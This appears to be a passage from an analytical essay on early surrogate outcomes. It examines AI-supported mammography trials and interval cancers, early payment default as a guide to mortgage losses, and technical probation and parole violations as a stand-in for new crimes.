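A screening manager who saw only the 2025 results would have concluded that AI-supported reading finds more cancers with little more than half the work, and would probably have adopted it. She would have no reason to reverse that decision after seeing the interval cancer result. That result also resolves a safety question left open by the detection results, because screening can find more cancers overall while missing more of a particular type. For example, the AI group had fewer screen-detected lobular cancers (31 against 40), which are often hard to see on a mammogram and more likely to become interval cancers. That difference may be due to chance. If single reading did miss more of these cancers, it missed too few to raise the total number of interval cancers beyond the margin.

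She would have been wrong to predict the benefit from the extra detections. If all 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group would have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. Detection was a good guide to whether the new method was acceptable but not to how much harm it prevented, and the method may have prevented none.

Neither result shows an effect on deaths, which MASAI has not reported. According to *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, published in November 2025, no study had provided direct evidence that AI-supported screening improves survival.

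The interval cancer results came four years and nine months after the first woman entered the trial, and more than three years after the last. By then clinics had begun to replace version 1.7 of the software. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that the programme she heads in Denmark's capital region had already moved to version 2.1.0. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to run updated software on them. This would show how a new version scores the mammograms of women whose outcomes are known, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

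### Other programmes and trials

The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues also found more cancers with AI, but in situ cancers made up more than half of the increase, compared with 30% in MASAI. The comparison was not randomised, and the 2025 paper did not report interval cancers. The German programme therefore has roughly the evidence that MASAI had after its detection analysis.

In Denmark's capital region, Lauritzen and colleagues compared 156,151 women screened after the introduction of AI with about 115,000 screened before it. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000, and the "interval cancer ratio", the share of all known cancers that appeared between screenings, fell from 30.3% to 26.7% (p = 0.049). Like sensitivity, this ratio improves when screening finds more cancers of any kind, so its fall does not by itself show the reduction in interval cancers that MASAI could not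 demonstrate.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the interval cancer rate. Before AI, screening detected 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women screened, which was 69.7% of the total and implies about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000. With AI, it detected 7.8 per 1,000, or 73.3% of the total, which again implies about 2.8. By this estimate, the interval cancer rate did not fall, and the percentage rose only because screening detected more cancers.

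Another weakness of the Danish comparison is that many of the women screened with AI had waited longer since their previous mammogram, which gave tumours more time to grow. The longer wait doesn't seem to explain the whole rise in detection. In the programme's early data, which Vejborg presented, detection rose from 0.64% to 0.96% even among women with similar waits, of between 2.33 and 2.66 years. Other changes between the two periods could still have affected the results.

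Studies of old mammograms had suggested that AI could prevent more interval cancers than MASAI's central estimate indicates. Transpara 1.7 gave its top score to 45% of the interval cancers in the Norwegian data of Larsen and colleagues. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of 115,973 mammograms, Google's software detected 25% of the interval cancers. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a flag prevents an interval cancer only if the radiologist acts on it and further tests find the tumour. At MASAI's safety check, radiologists had recalled only 14% of the women with the top score.

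A bigger effect may require a better test as well as a better reading of the same image. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial in which software selected women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or no MRI. They first published the number of cancers that MRI found. Their main outcome, over 27 months, was any interval cancer, invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower with MRI. The early and later results agree much better here than in MASAI, but they concern MRI for a small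 group of high-risk women, so they can't show that AI-supported reading of mammograms prevents interval cancers.

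## How well does early payment default predict the fate of a loan?

A mortgage lender gets its first results much sooner than a screening programme does. The first payment on a US mortgage is usually due within two months of closing, and missing it is called a first payment default. About eight months after closing, the lender also knows which new loans are early payment defaults.

US officials define early payment default in two ways. The handbook page *Early Default Intervention* defines it as being 60 days behind, while *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025*, an annual report from FHA's parent department, HUD, counts borrowers who miss at least three of their first six payments. A borrower who falls two payments behind and then catches up counts as an early payment default in the handbook but not in the annual report.

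Lenders also learn something about why a borrower defaulted. Under the handbook, the lender must try to interview the borrower by the 61st day of delinquency and report a reason for the default by the 90th. But that reason may depend on the borrower's account, and a borrower who lied about his income to get the loan has little incentive to admit it.

### Why early and late defaults have different causes

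HUD believes such a quick default reflects a defect in the underwriting, the lender's check on whether the borrower can repay, or in the standards behind it. A borrower who invented a salary or could never afford the payments runs out of money quickly, and a closer look at payslips and bank statements might have revealed the problem. But the underwriter could not have foreseen an illness or job loss in the sixth year.

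Borrowers can also have bad luck in the first six months, but there is less time for it to happen. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans. A hundred borrowers invented their incomes, and 60 of them default within six payments. Another 2,000 are honest but have no savings, so each month those still paying have a 0.2% risk of default. For everyone else the monthly risk is 0.1%.

| Borrowers | Number | Default within six payments | Default within five years |
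|---|---|---|---|
| Invented income | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| No savings | 2,000 | 24 | 226 |
| Everyone else | 7,900 | 47 | 460 |
| All | 10,000 | 131 | 766 |

Borrowers with invented incomes account for 46% of the early defaults but only 10% of all defaults over five years. Early default is therefore the better measure of how well the lender catches false incomes, because most defaults over five years are by other borrowers who ran into misfortune, and these would make a difference in detection hard to see.

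Early payment default is a poor measure of other checks. If the lender refused everyone with an invented income, it would prevent 60 early defaults and 80 in total. If it instead required borrowers without savings to build up a reserve, and this halved their monthly risk of default, it would prevent 12 early defaults but about 110 in total. An evaluator who counted only early defaults would rate the income check five times as highly, although the reserve prevents more defaults overall. An inflated appraisal can stay hidden even longer, because the lender may not discover that the house is worth too little until it has to sell.

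How bad an underwriting decision turns out to be sometimes depends on the later economy. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) examines mortgages that US lenders made between 2004 and 2016. It counts a loan as a default if, within 24 months, it fell 90 days behind, entered foreclosure, was written off or was linked to a bankruptcy. Among 2007 loans, borrowers with almost no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than similar borrowers who had borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. For 2016 purchase loans, the gap was 0.9 points. House prices fell by an average of 12% in the two years after the 2007 purchases and rose by 12% after the 2016 ones. Approving a loan with almost no down payment was a much worse decision in 2007 than in 2016, but an underwriter could not have known that from the application alone.

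### How many early defaulters end in a loss?

A borrower who falls behind can still catch up, refinance, or sell the house and repay the loan from the proceeds. Demyanyk, Koijen and Van Hemert (2011), in *Determinants and Consequences of Mortgage Default*, give some idea of how often delinquency gets worse instead. They studied subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit, and Alt-A loans, which fell between subprime and prime, from September 2004 to July 2009. One of their figures gives the number of borrowers who took each step towards foreclosure, split by credit score. Adding up the groups gives these totals:

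| Step | Borrowers | As a share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| From up to date to 30 days behind | 14,383 | – |
| From 30 to 60 days behind | 6,780 | 47% |
| From 60 to 90 days behind | 4,462 | 66% |
| From 90 or more days behind to foreclosure | 2,993 | 67% |

Foreclosures in the last row equal 21% of the delinquencies in the first row, 44% of those that reached 60 days and 67% of those that reached 90. The choice between HUD's definition and the handbook's therefore matters, because a borrower three payments behind is much more likely to end up in foreclosure than one who is two behind.

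These percentages are rough because the rows count events rather than follow one group of borrowers over time. Some people who fell behind in 2009 entered foreclosure after the data ended. The last row also leaves out the 24% of foreclosures in which the borrower had not been 90 days behind the month before. Including them would raise the 21% to about 27%. On the other hand, house prices collapsed during these years, so fewer borrowers could avoid foreclosure by selling. The table also covers delinquencies on loans of any age, and a default on the third payment may turn out worse than one in the third year.

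Some borrowers who catch up on their payments fall behind again. FHA lenders can offer help such as a modified loan with lower payments. HUD reports that 58% of borrowers who received such help in the last quarter of the 2024 financial year were behind again within a year, and more than half of those were at least 90 days behind. Of borrowers who received help in 2020 or early 2021, 11% were behind again within a year. In September 2025, 30% of serious delinquencies were the borrower's first, compared with 53% in January 2018. An evaluator who recorded a loan as safe when the borrower first caught up would often have to change that record later.

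### How many losses began with an early default?

Even if most early defaulters ended in a loss, most losses could still come from people who paid on time for years. Let e be the share of loans that default early, p the share of those that end in a loss, and L the share of all loans that end in a loss. Then

share of losses that began with an early default = e × p / L

HUD gives e and a loss rate for each year's loans. Finding p requires following individual loans, but since p can't exceed 1, the answer can't exceed e / L. The table shows this upper limit for FHA loans, excluding the riskiest group, in which borrowers had a credit score below 640, borrowed more than 95% of the home's value and had debt payments above 40% of their income.

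| Year of loan | Early payment default | Loss rate so far | Most of the losses that early defaulters could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.36% | 1.26% | 29% |
| 2016 | 0.32% | 1.34% | 24% |
| 2017 | 0.68% | 1.46% | 47% |
| 2019 | 0.62% | 1.58% | 39% |
| 2020 | 3.71% | 1.54% | no limit |

For the 2014 loans, at least 71% of the losses came from borrowers who had not defaulted early. If half of the early defaulters ended in a loss, the other borrowers account for 86%. Both figures still hold as minimums if HUD's loss rate is a share of the money lent rather than of the loans. Lenders rarely lose the full amount of a loan, so more loans would then have lost money than the rate suggests, and early defaulters could account for an even smaller share of the losses.

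The 2020 row shows how an early default can wrongly suggest poor underwriting. The early default rate was six times the 2019 rate, but the loss rate so far is slightly lower than 2019's. When the pandemic began, many people lost their income within weeks of getting a mortgage. The government let them pause their payments, and HUD's rate presumably counts the paused payments as missed. House prices then rose, which made it easier to sell without a loss.

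Hurricanes may explain some of the jump in 2017. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHA Issues Disaster Related Waiver For Early Payment Default Reviews* (2018) reports that the FHA expected more early defaults in areas hit by Harvey, Irma and Maria.

Within a single year, however, early default separated risky loans from safer ones quite well. In every year from 2014 to 2023, even 2020, the riskiest group's early default rate was 2.1 to 3.5 times that of other loans, and its loss rate was 2.3 to 2.6 times as high. This resembles the difference between individual-level and trial-level association, because early default can identify the riskier borrowers and still be an unreliable guide to whether this year's lending was worse than last year's. A fair comparison of two underwriting methods therefore needs loans made in the same months and places.

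It also needs the same reporting rules. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, found that the share of FHA loans at least 90 days behind rose from 3.57% in September 2025 to 5.23% in January 2026. It attributes 92% of the rise to the way lenders report a policy change. Since October 2025, borrowers have had to complete a trial payment plan before getting permanent help, so they are presumably counted as delinquent for longer.

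### The loans of 2006 and 2007

The best-known case of early payment default giving a useful warning is the US subprime crisis. Investors who bought subprime loans could often make the lender buy back any that defaulted in the first few months. Such defaults surged on loans made in 2006. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007 after a wave of buyback demands, before most of the losses on subprime loans had occurred.

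Waiting for later results would have been expensive. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, which cover prime as well as subprime mortgages, the share of purchase loans that defaulted within 24 months rose from 3.5% for loans made in 2004 to 5.1% for 2005, 8.6% for 2006 and 11.8% for 2007. But the last of the 2006 loans did not reach 24 months until December 2008, after lenders had made all the 2007 loans and nearly all the 2008 ones.

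A statistical model could not replace early results. Kiefer and Mayock trained a model on one year's loans, using facts that lenders knew at the time, such as credit score, debts and down payment. They then used it to predict defaults on another year's loans. The model trained on 2006 loans predicted a default rate of about 7.4% for 2007 purchase loans, 37% below the actual rate of 11.8%. When trained on 2007 loans, the model predicted more than four times as many defaults on 2015 purchase loans as occurred.

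Kiefer and Mayock then gave the model the actual figures for local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the following two years. For the 2007 purchase loans, the shortfall shrank from 37% to 12%, so these three trends explain much but not all of the error. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, usually did worse than the ordinary model when given the same information.

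Researchers disagree about why such models failed. Rajan, Seru and Vig, whose work Kiefer and Mayock discuss, blame securitisation, or selling loans on to investors. In their view, lenders who planned to sell their loans stopped gathering information that doesn't appear in the standard data, such as how secure an applicant's job is. Kiefer and Mayock object that models also failed after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They argue that the link between the information on a loan application and the borrower's later fate keeps changing. A high debt burden, for example, is riskier just before a recession than just before a boom.

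Early defaults could help show whether careless lending or a recession caused a lender's losses. Careless lending should produce more early defaults even while house prices are rising and jobs are plentiful, whereas a later recession mainly produces late ones. New Century's troubles began before unemployment rose, which suggests careless lending, although house prices had already started to weaken. Both causes can also contribute, since a recession does more damage to badly chosen loans.

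The same instability makes it harder to convert early defaults into expected losses. If 40% of early defaults ended in a loss among loans made before a boom, the share could be far higher among loans made before a crash.

### What borrowers do before a late default

Zhao, Witts and Xiao (2026), in *Consumers' Path to Mortgage Delinquency*, looked for signs of later trouble in the credit records of more than nine million Canadian mortgage holders from 2015 to 2024. They compared a random sample of borrowers who had kept paying with borrowers who fell 30 days behind on a mortgage after at least 24 months without doing so. The 24-month requirement excludes early payment defaults, so the study covers only later arrears.

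Borrowers who missed a mortgage payment had begun to use more of the limits on their credit cards and credit lines about two years earlier. Between one and two years before the missed payment, more of them began to miss payments on other debts, starting with credit cards. Both trends accelerated in the last six months. People miss other payments first to protect their homes, so a borrower can have a perfect mortgage record while the rest of his finances are failing.

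Zhao and colleagues used these signs to predict who would fall behind on a mortgage in the next six months. Card use and card arrears, including their interaction with the credit score, accounted for over 70% of the model's explanatory power. When they added details from the original mortgage application, the ratio of mortgage payments to income and the ratio of the loan to the home's value together accounted for 0.7%.

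Checks at application can still be useful. The study excludes borrowers who fell behind within two years, and that group would include most of those who couldn't afford the payment from the start. Among the remaining borrowers, the original application was of little help in predicting default, which fits the idea that late defaults usually have causes that arose after the loan was made.

The direction of change in a borrower's credit score also matters. Demyanyk and colleagues found that a borrower whose score had dropped from 800 to 700 in six months was more likely to default than one whose score had risen from 600 to 700. A lender that tracks card debt and credit scores can therefore predict some late defaults before the borrower first misses a mortgage payment. An early default count would record these borrowers as successes.

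Zhao and colleagues report that their model, built on data up to 2019, closely followed Canada's mortgage delinquency rate from 2020 to 2024. Their chart rescales the predicted and actual rates before comparing them, so it shows that the model predicted the rises and falls correctly, but not whether it predicted the right number of defaults. Kiefer and Mayock's models got the number of defaults wrong.

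### Comparing software with human underwriters

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its software or its staff approve better loans. In the example of 10,000 loans, say that staff phone employers and catch every invented income, but miss applicants' lack of savings. The software reads bank accounts and makes people without savings build up a reserve, but misses the invented incomes. The loans staff approve have fewer early defaults (71 against 119), but those the software approves have fewer over five years (about 656 against 686). Any comparison of automated and human underwriting can depend on its outcome window in this way, so it helps to check the window before accepting the result.

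Kiefer and Mayock used a 24-month window, which is long enough to include many job losses but shorter than the whole life of a loan. Their study included no human underwriters, so the failure of their models doesn't show that people would have foreseen the crash. They also note that research on lenders that rely heavily on technology has concentrated on efficiency. One study they cite found that such lenders process mortgage applications about 20% faster than others, but faster decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. They complain that researchers have paid little attention to the risk that the models are wrong.

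FHA's system for monitoring lenders also uses a two-year window. HUD's *Single Family Neighborhood Watch* (2024) defines a lender's "compare ratio" as the lender's rate of serious delinquency and insurance claims divided by the rate for all FHA loans in the same area. In its example, a lender with a rate of 1.47% in an area with a rate of 2.33% has a ratio of 63%. FHA checks the ratios every quarter, and a lender may lose the authority to underwrite FHA loans in an area if its ratio there exceeds 200% and its rate is also above the national one. HUD's Office of Inspector General found that one lender had closed a branch that was nearing the limit and opened another nearby, but it found no systemic problem.

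Dividing by the local rate removes much of the effect of a hurricane or a factory closure, since these also affect neighbouring lenders, but it doesn't adjust for the kind of borrower a lender serves. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Lenders Laud FHA's New Metric, Potential Liability a Big Concern* reports that lenders found it hard to serve people with credit scores below 640 without getting into trouble over their ratio. According to HUD's *Changes to Analysis* (2023), the department added a measure in 2015 that compares a lender's results in each credit score band with benchmarks for that band. A high rate is only a reason to investigate, and HUD acknowledges in a regulatory notice that high default and claim rates do not in themselves mean that a lender has violated its rules.

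The same adjustments would help in comparing software with staff, but random assignment would be better. If the lender randomly sent half of its applications to software alone and half to software with human review, the two groups would have similar borrowers and face the same economy. The lender would have to count defaults per application and also record how many loans it made in each group, because a reviewer who refused everyone would have no defaults.

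Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons, since lenders hold most of the necessary records. The public version of HUD's *Neighborhood Watch* has no data on individual loans, and HUD limits access to the version that does. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, publish payment histories for millions of loans. A researcher could use these to see how loans that defaulted early ended, but the files don't show which approved loans a person had reviewed or which applicants a reviewer had turned away.

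## Do technical violations stand in for new crimes?

A parole board can get early signs of how a decision to release someone is turning out. The person may miss an appointment with a parole officer in the first week, while a new crime may come years later or never. In the United States, probation is a sentence served at home instead of in prison, and parole is supervision after prison. Both come with rules, such as paying court fees, reporting to an officer and passing drug tests. Breaking such a rule is a technical violation, for which a judge or parole board can revoke probation or parole and send the person to jail or prison.

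Schuman reports in *Criminal Violations* (2022) that nearly four million Americans are under supervision. The authorities eventually find a third of them in violation of a condition, and these violations send 350,000 people to prison each year. About half of the cases involve new crimes, and the rest are technical violations.

If technical violations stood in for new crimes, a court that adopted a risk score to help it decide whom to release could learn whether the score works by counting violations after a few weeks. Corrections officials have long relied on a similar idea, which *It's Not Technically a Crime* (Campbell, 2016) calls the "readiness assumption", that people's behaviour under supervision shows whether they are ready to live without it. On this view, someone who breaks the rules may well commit a crime next, and returning them to prison prevents it.

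In *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, Rose (2021) found that 62% of North Carolina probation terms that began between 2006 and 2010 included at least one recorded violation. The person had not paid fees in half of all terms and had failed to report to an officer in 29%. Only 4% included a new felony charge. A court that counted every violation as a failure would conclude that most of its decisions to grant probation were mistakes.

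### The 2011 North Carolina reform

Ordinary records can't show how many people who break probation rules would have committed crimes, because many of them go to prison instead. Rose estimated the number using a change in North Carolina law. Until December 2011, judges could revoke probation for any technical violation. After that, they could revoke it only for a new crime or for absconding (fleeing supervision), with a rare exception for people who had already served two short confinements for violations. Many people who would have gone to prison under the old law instead stayed at home or were confined for up to 90 days.

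Crime rates might have changed even without the reform, so Rose used people on unsupervised probation as a comparison group. They have no probation officer, and fewer than 1% lose their probation in the first year, so the reform hardly affected them. Their arrest rate had closely tracked that of supervised probationers for more than three years before the reform.

Before the reform, 14.9% of supervised probationers had their probation revoked for a technical violation within a year, and police arrested 28.7% for a new crime. After the reform, revocations fell by 5.3 percentage points and arrests increased by 2.0 points relative to the comparison group. Rose counted only each person's first event, so nobody appears in both figures.

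For every 1,000 probationers, then, there were 53.2 fewer revocations and 19.6 more arrests. If nobody else's behaviour changed, the extra arrests must all have been of people who would have been in prison under the old rules. This gives

share of spared people arrested = rise in arrests / fall in revocations = 19.6 / 53.2 = 37%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 46%.

The calculation assumes that the reform affected arrests only by keeping people out of prison. If milder punishment also made probationers more willing to commit crimes, some of the extra arrests would have been of people who would have stayed on probation anyway, and the true share would be below 37%. Rose checked this by looking at arrests of people who had not yet broken a rule, and found no increase. By a rough calculation, the test's margin of error allows a rise of about 2% in the arrest rate. A rise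 that large would account for about 0.5 of the 2.0 points and lower the share to about 27%.

Rose's estimates also show how well the old rules separated people who would reoffend from people who wouldn't. The table converts the estimates into numbers per 1,000 probationers. It leaves out the tenth or so who lost their probation even under the new rules, such as absconders.

| | Arrest within a year if left free | No arrest within a year | All |
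|---|---|---|---|
| **Revoked under the old rules** | 22 | 37 | 59 |
| **Not revoked** | 317 | 624 | 941 |
| **All** | 339 | 661 | 1,000 |

The old rules led to revocation for 6% of the people who would not have reoffended and missed 94% of those who would. An evaluator who counted each revocation as a mistaken grant of probation would have been wrong 63% of the time, judged by first-year arrests. A clean record was also weak evidence that someone would not reoffend, since police arrested 34% of the people whose probation was not revoked under the rules.

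The gap between 37% and 34% somewhat understates the value of the rules, because someone who breaks a rule in the eighth month has only four months left in the year to be arrested. Rose compares the 37% with the 29% of all probationers arrested before the reform and concludes that revocation did meaningfully better than chance. Even so, most of the people whose probation was revoked would not have been arrested that year.

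The result differed greatly by race. Among black probationers, revocations fell by 7.4 percentage points and arrests rose by 2.3, so police arrested about 31% of those spared revocation. Among other probationers, revocations fell by 3.6 points and arrests rose by 2.0, so the share was 56%. Revocation was therefore a fairly good sign of a coming arrest for other probationers but almost no sign for black probationers. Among people who would not have reoffended, the old rules led to revocation for 9.1% of black probationers and 2.5% of others.

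Rose found little evidence that biased enforcement caused the difference. When black and other probationers broke the same kind of rule, officers were equally likely to recommend revocation and judges were equally likely to order it. Black probationers broke more rules, perhaps because they had less money for fees or found it harder to travel to appointments. Officers could still have been biased in ways these comparisons miss.

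The racial pattern may not hold elsewhere. For federal cases closed in 2021, figures in a memo published by the U.S. Department of Justice imply a technical revocation rate of about 15% for black people and 18% to 19% for white people. Those figures don't show how many of the people revoked would have reoffended, so a federal evaluator would need to estimate that separately.

### Which violations resemble new crimes?

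The reform changed the punishment for several kinds of violation at once, so it's impossible to tell from the arrest figures alone which rules were useful. Rose therefore built a statistical model of when people break each kind of rule and when police arrest them, and used it to simulate enforcing different sets of rules over three years.

Rules about fees and fines performed worst. For black men, revoking probation for drug violations instead of unpaid fees would catch 2 to 3 percentage points more of those who would reoffend, and would imprison 12 points fewer of those who wouldn't. This is partly because unpaid fees build up late in a term, after police have already arrested many of the riskiest people. But even when Rose ignored timing, black men who couldn't pay were less likely to reoffend than those who could. Drug rules and reporting rules performed about equally well.

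Unpaid fees made up 34% of all recorded violations, more than any other kind, so simply counting violations gives the most weight to one of the least informative kinds.

Campbell used records from Washington State to test how well a scale designed to predict new felonies predicted technical violations. According to a Portland State University summary, the sample was 31,583 releases from 2008 to 2011, each followed for 24 months. If violations and crimes came from the same underlying tendency, the scale should predict both about equally well.

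For men, it predicted both serious and nonserious violations significantly worse than it predicted new felonies. The exceptions were absconding and repeated nonserious violations (six or more), which somewhat resembled new crime. For women, Campbell found no significant difference, but women had fewer violations, which made a difference harder to detect.

This evidence is indirect, because an evaluator wants to know whether a person who breaks a rule is then more likely to commit a crime, and the scale shows only whether similar people commit crimes and break rules. A violation could be a useful warning because it reflects something the scale misses, such as a recent relapse into drug use. Still, the results for absconding and repeated violations seem sensible. They fit Rose's finding that reporting rules work better than fee rules, and absconding is more informative to an evaluator than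 falling behind on a monthly fee.

If violations were reliable warnings of new crimes, we might expect confining violators to prevent some of those crimes. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy tested this in *Confinement for Technical Violations of Community Supervision* (2012). Some officers used confinement much more often than others, and the state tried to give every officer a similar mix of low-risk and high-risk people. A violator's chance of confinement therefore depended partly on which officer he got. The researchers followed 1,273 violators for 36 months and counted their new felony convictions.

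In every version of the analysis, confinement was associated with more people reoffending. The researchers offer two explanations. Confinement might itself make people more likely to reoffend, for example by keeping them out of work. Or the stricter officers might have been better at spotting dangerous people, and so confined people who were already more likely to reoffend.

The study is weak evidence against using violations as a warning sign. Violators spent about 30 days in confinement on average, which is too short to prevent many crimes directly. The sample was also a small part of the 70,398 people with violations, limited mainly to those who had a single officer throughout. The study does show that a programme can't count each confined violator as a crime prevented.

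### Crimes recorded as technical violations

Some technical violations are better evidence of crime than their label suggests. An officer may know that a parolee has committed a burglary and still send him back to prison for missing appointments. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, says this route is attractive because a parole hearing needs no jury and has a lower standard of proof. The authorities only have to show that a violation is more likely than not, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

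*Revocations for Failure to Comply with Supervision Conditions and Sentencing Outcomes* (2022), from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, examined federal cases closed in fiscal year 2021. Technical violations were the official reason for 66% of revocations, but about 34% of those cases also had new criminal activity on record. The remaining, purely technical cases made up 43% of all revocations.

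The study also found that courts rarely revoked supervision over a single violation. Cases that ended in revocation averaged ten violations, compared with six in other cases with violations. Federal officials classify even possession of weapons or illegal drugs as "technical" violations.

In City Journal's analysis of Pennsylvania from January 2024 to October 2025, 1,047 of the 5,596 parolees who returned to prison for technical violations (18.7%) also had a new arrest. Adding people whose violations suggested a crime, such as assault or drug use, raised the share to more than a third. Also adding absconders raised it to nearly half.

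The higher figures need some care. A positive drug test is evidence of an illegal act, but it is also what made the person a technical violator, so counting it as a new crime makes technical violations and new crimes agree by definition. Absconding may mean that someone is hiding a crime, or that he is afraid of going back to prison over unpaid fees. Arrests are firmer evidence, and more than 80% of the Pennsylvania cases had no arrest.

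A revocation labelled "technical" is therefore stronger evidence of crime than one would expect from the label. But this does little to make missed appointments useful as an early surrogate, because if police have already arrested someone, the evaluator can use the arrest instead. Rose excluded such cases by counting a revocation as technical only if no arrest came before it, so the 37% describes people whose crimes, if any, had not yet led to an arrest.

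### Closer supervision finds more violations

Officers can record only the violations they learn about. Someone who takes a drug test every week has more chances to fail than someone who takes one every few months, even if both use drugs equally often.

This matters especially for judging a risk score, because officials often use the score to decide how closely to watch someone. The Washington State Institute reports that the state required people with the highest risk of violent crime to meet their officer at least three times a month. People at moderate risk had to meet once a month and once more each quarter outside the office, and many at lower risk only had to report changes at a computer terminal.

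Suppose each meeting has a 5% chance of revealing a violation, whatever the person's risk. Over six months, each person in the high-risk group has 18 meetings and each person in the moderate group has 8. About 60% of the high-risk group and 34% of the moderate group would have at least one recorded violation. The score would seem to predict rule-breaking well, even though the two groups behaved the same way.

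Real supervision appears to have a similar effect. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania study in which LaForest-Tucker found that more intense supervision produced more parole violations but had little effect on arrests. It also describes a Philadelphia experiment in which Hyatt and Barnes assigned 447 probationers to a programme with at least twice the usual number of meetings, home visits, phone calls and drug tests. After 12 months, these probationers had committed offences at the same rate as people under ordinary supervision.

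Local practice varies too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Probation and Supervised Release Violations* reports that 4.5% of people under federal supervision in Connecticut had violations, compared with 34.3% in western Missouri. Differences in the people under supervision may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. If a court used violation rates to compare a risk score in one district with a judge's decisions in another, it could end up measuring differences between the probation offices instead.

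In 2000 Kansas removed surveillance altogether for some people leaving prison. It ended post-prison supervision for a group with minor convictions who had been imprisoned for breaking probation rules. Sakoda compared them with similar people the change did not affect. According to the study's abstract, reposted by ACSOL (2024), a group that campaigns on sex-offence laws, the share who returned to prison fell by 28.5 percentage points from a baseline of 35%. When Kansas brought supervision back in 2013, the share rose by 17.5 points, with no detectable fall in reoffending. Ending supervision also closed the racial gap in returns to prison.

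Brinkman and colleagues found much the same in Illinois, which in December 2022 cut supervision after prison from 12 months to 6 for people convicted of less serious felonies. Returns to prison fell by about 10 percentage points, almost entirely because of fewer technical revocations. Returns for new crimes did not change, and court records from Cook County, which includes Chicago, showed no increase in crime either.

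These results can be consistent with Rose's finding that police arrested 37% of those whom the reform kept out of prison, because Rose counted any arrest, even for a minor offence. Many arrests lead neither to a conviction nor to prison, and the Kansas and Illinois studies would miss most of those.

A study of North Carolina points the other way. In 2011 the state introduced nine months of supervision for some prisoners whom it would previously have released without any. Brinkman and colleagues report that Banan and Macdonald found that about a quarter of the newly supervised people went back to prison for violations, while returns for new convictions fell. Supervision may have deterred some crimes, and revocations may have prevented others by keeping people in prison. Officials may also have responded to some new crimes by revoking supervision instead of prosecuting.

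### Revocation hides later crimes

Revoking a person's release, like refusing a loan, prevents an evaluator from seeing what the person would have done, in this case whether they would have committed a new crime. But revocation happens after the release decision and in response to the technical violation that serves as the surrogate.

Returning parolees to prison for technical violations can make a good surrogate look useless. Suppose 100 parolees fail a drug test, and 80 of them would commit a crime within a year if they stayed free. If the parole board immediately returns all 100 to prison, the records will show 100 failed tests and no new crimes. An analyst who ignored the revocations would wrongly conclude that failing a drug test predicts a low risk of new crime.

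It also distorts comparisons between policies. Arrests rose in North Carolina after the reform, but Rose's tests suggest that probationers behaved about the same as before and spent more time where police could arrest them. Similarly, a strict parole office can have fewer arrests than a lenient one without changing anyone's behaviour.

Evaluators can handle part of this by recording how long each person was free and ending the observation at revocation. That works if people whose probation is revoked are otherwise like those who remain free, but Rose found that people at high risk of arrest also tended to be at high risk of revocation. Rose's model accounts for this by using people with more than one probation term. If someone's first term ends quickly in an arrest and the second ends quickly in a revocation, that is evidence that the two risks are correlated.

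### Measures that count both as recidivism

Many official figures for recidivism, or reoffending after punishment, combine new crimes and technical violations. A risk tool built to predict this combined measure may partly predict who will miss appointments.

The US federal prison system uses such a tool, PATTERN, under the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release by taking part in approved programmes, and those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can earn them faster. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, says the tool is meant to assess people's risk of engaging in crime after release.

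PATTERN's general scale predicts an outcome broader than crime. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines general recidivism as any return to federal prison custody or any new arrest within three years, apart from most traffic offences. Someone returned to prison for missed drug tests therefore counts the same as someone arrested for robbery.

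The review followed 40,293 people released in the 2019 financial year. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women met this definition. The review measured accuracy with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random scores would give 0.5, and PATTERN's results ranged from 0.745 to 0.776.

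These figures don't show how well the general scale predicts new crimes, as distinct from technical violations. PATTERN also has a scale for violent recidivism, which counts only arrests for violent offences, and its accuracy fell within the same range. The tool can therefore predict more than technical violations, but the violence scale's accuracy doesn't show how well the general scale predicts theft or fraud.

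*Technically Speaking* (Bhati, 2023) gives a rough idea of how much of the mixed outcome consists of technical violations. Among 29,946 people released under the First Step Act between 2020 and 2022, the official recidivism rate was 12.4%. Of the people released, 8.5% had been rearrested for new crimes and 3.9% had returned to prison for technical violations, so violations made up 31% of the recidivism. That share could differ in the group the official review followed, which left prison earlier and had more time to reoffend.

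A mixed measure of recidivism can move in the opposite direction from crime. Before North Carolina's reform, 43.6% of supervised probationers had a technical revocation or a new arrest in their first year. The reform lowered this total by 3.3 points, because revocations fell by 5.3 points while arrests rose by 2.0.

Replacing the mixed outcome might also make PATTERN's errors differ less by race. According to the review, the general scale overpredicted recidivism for black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The federal prison system has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a measure based on new convictions, which could reduce part of the problem, according to the review. As of August 2024, the agency did not know when that measure would be ready.

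### Arrest as a measure of crime

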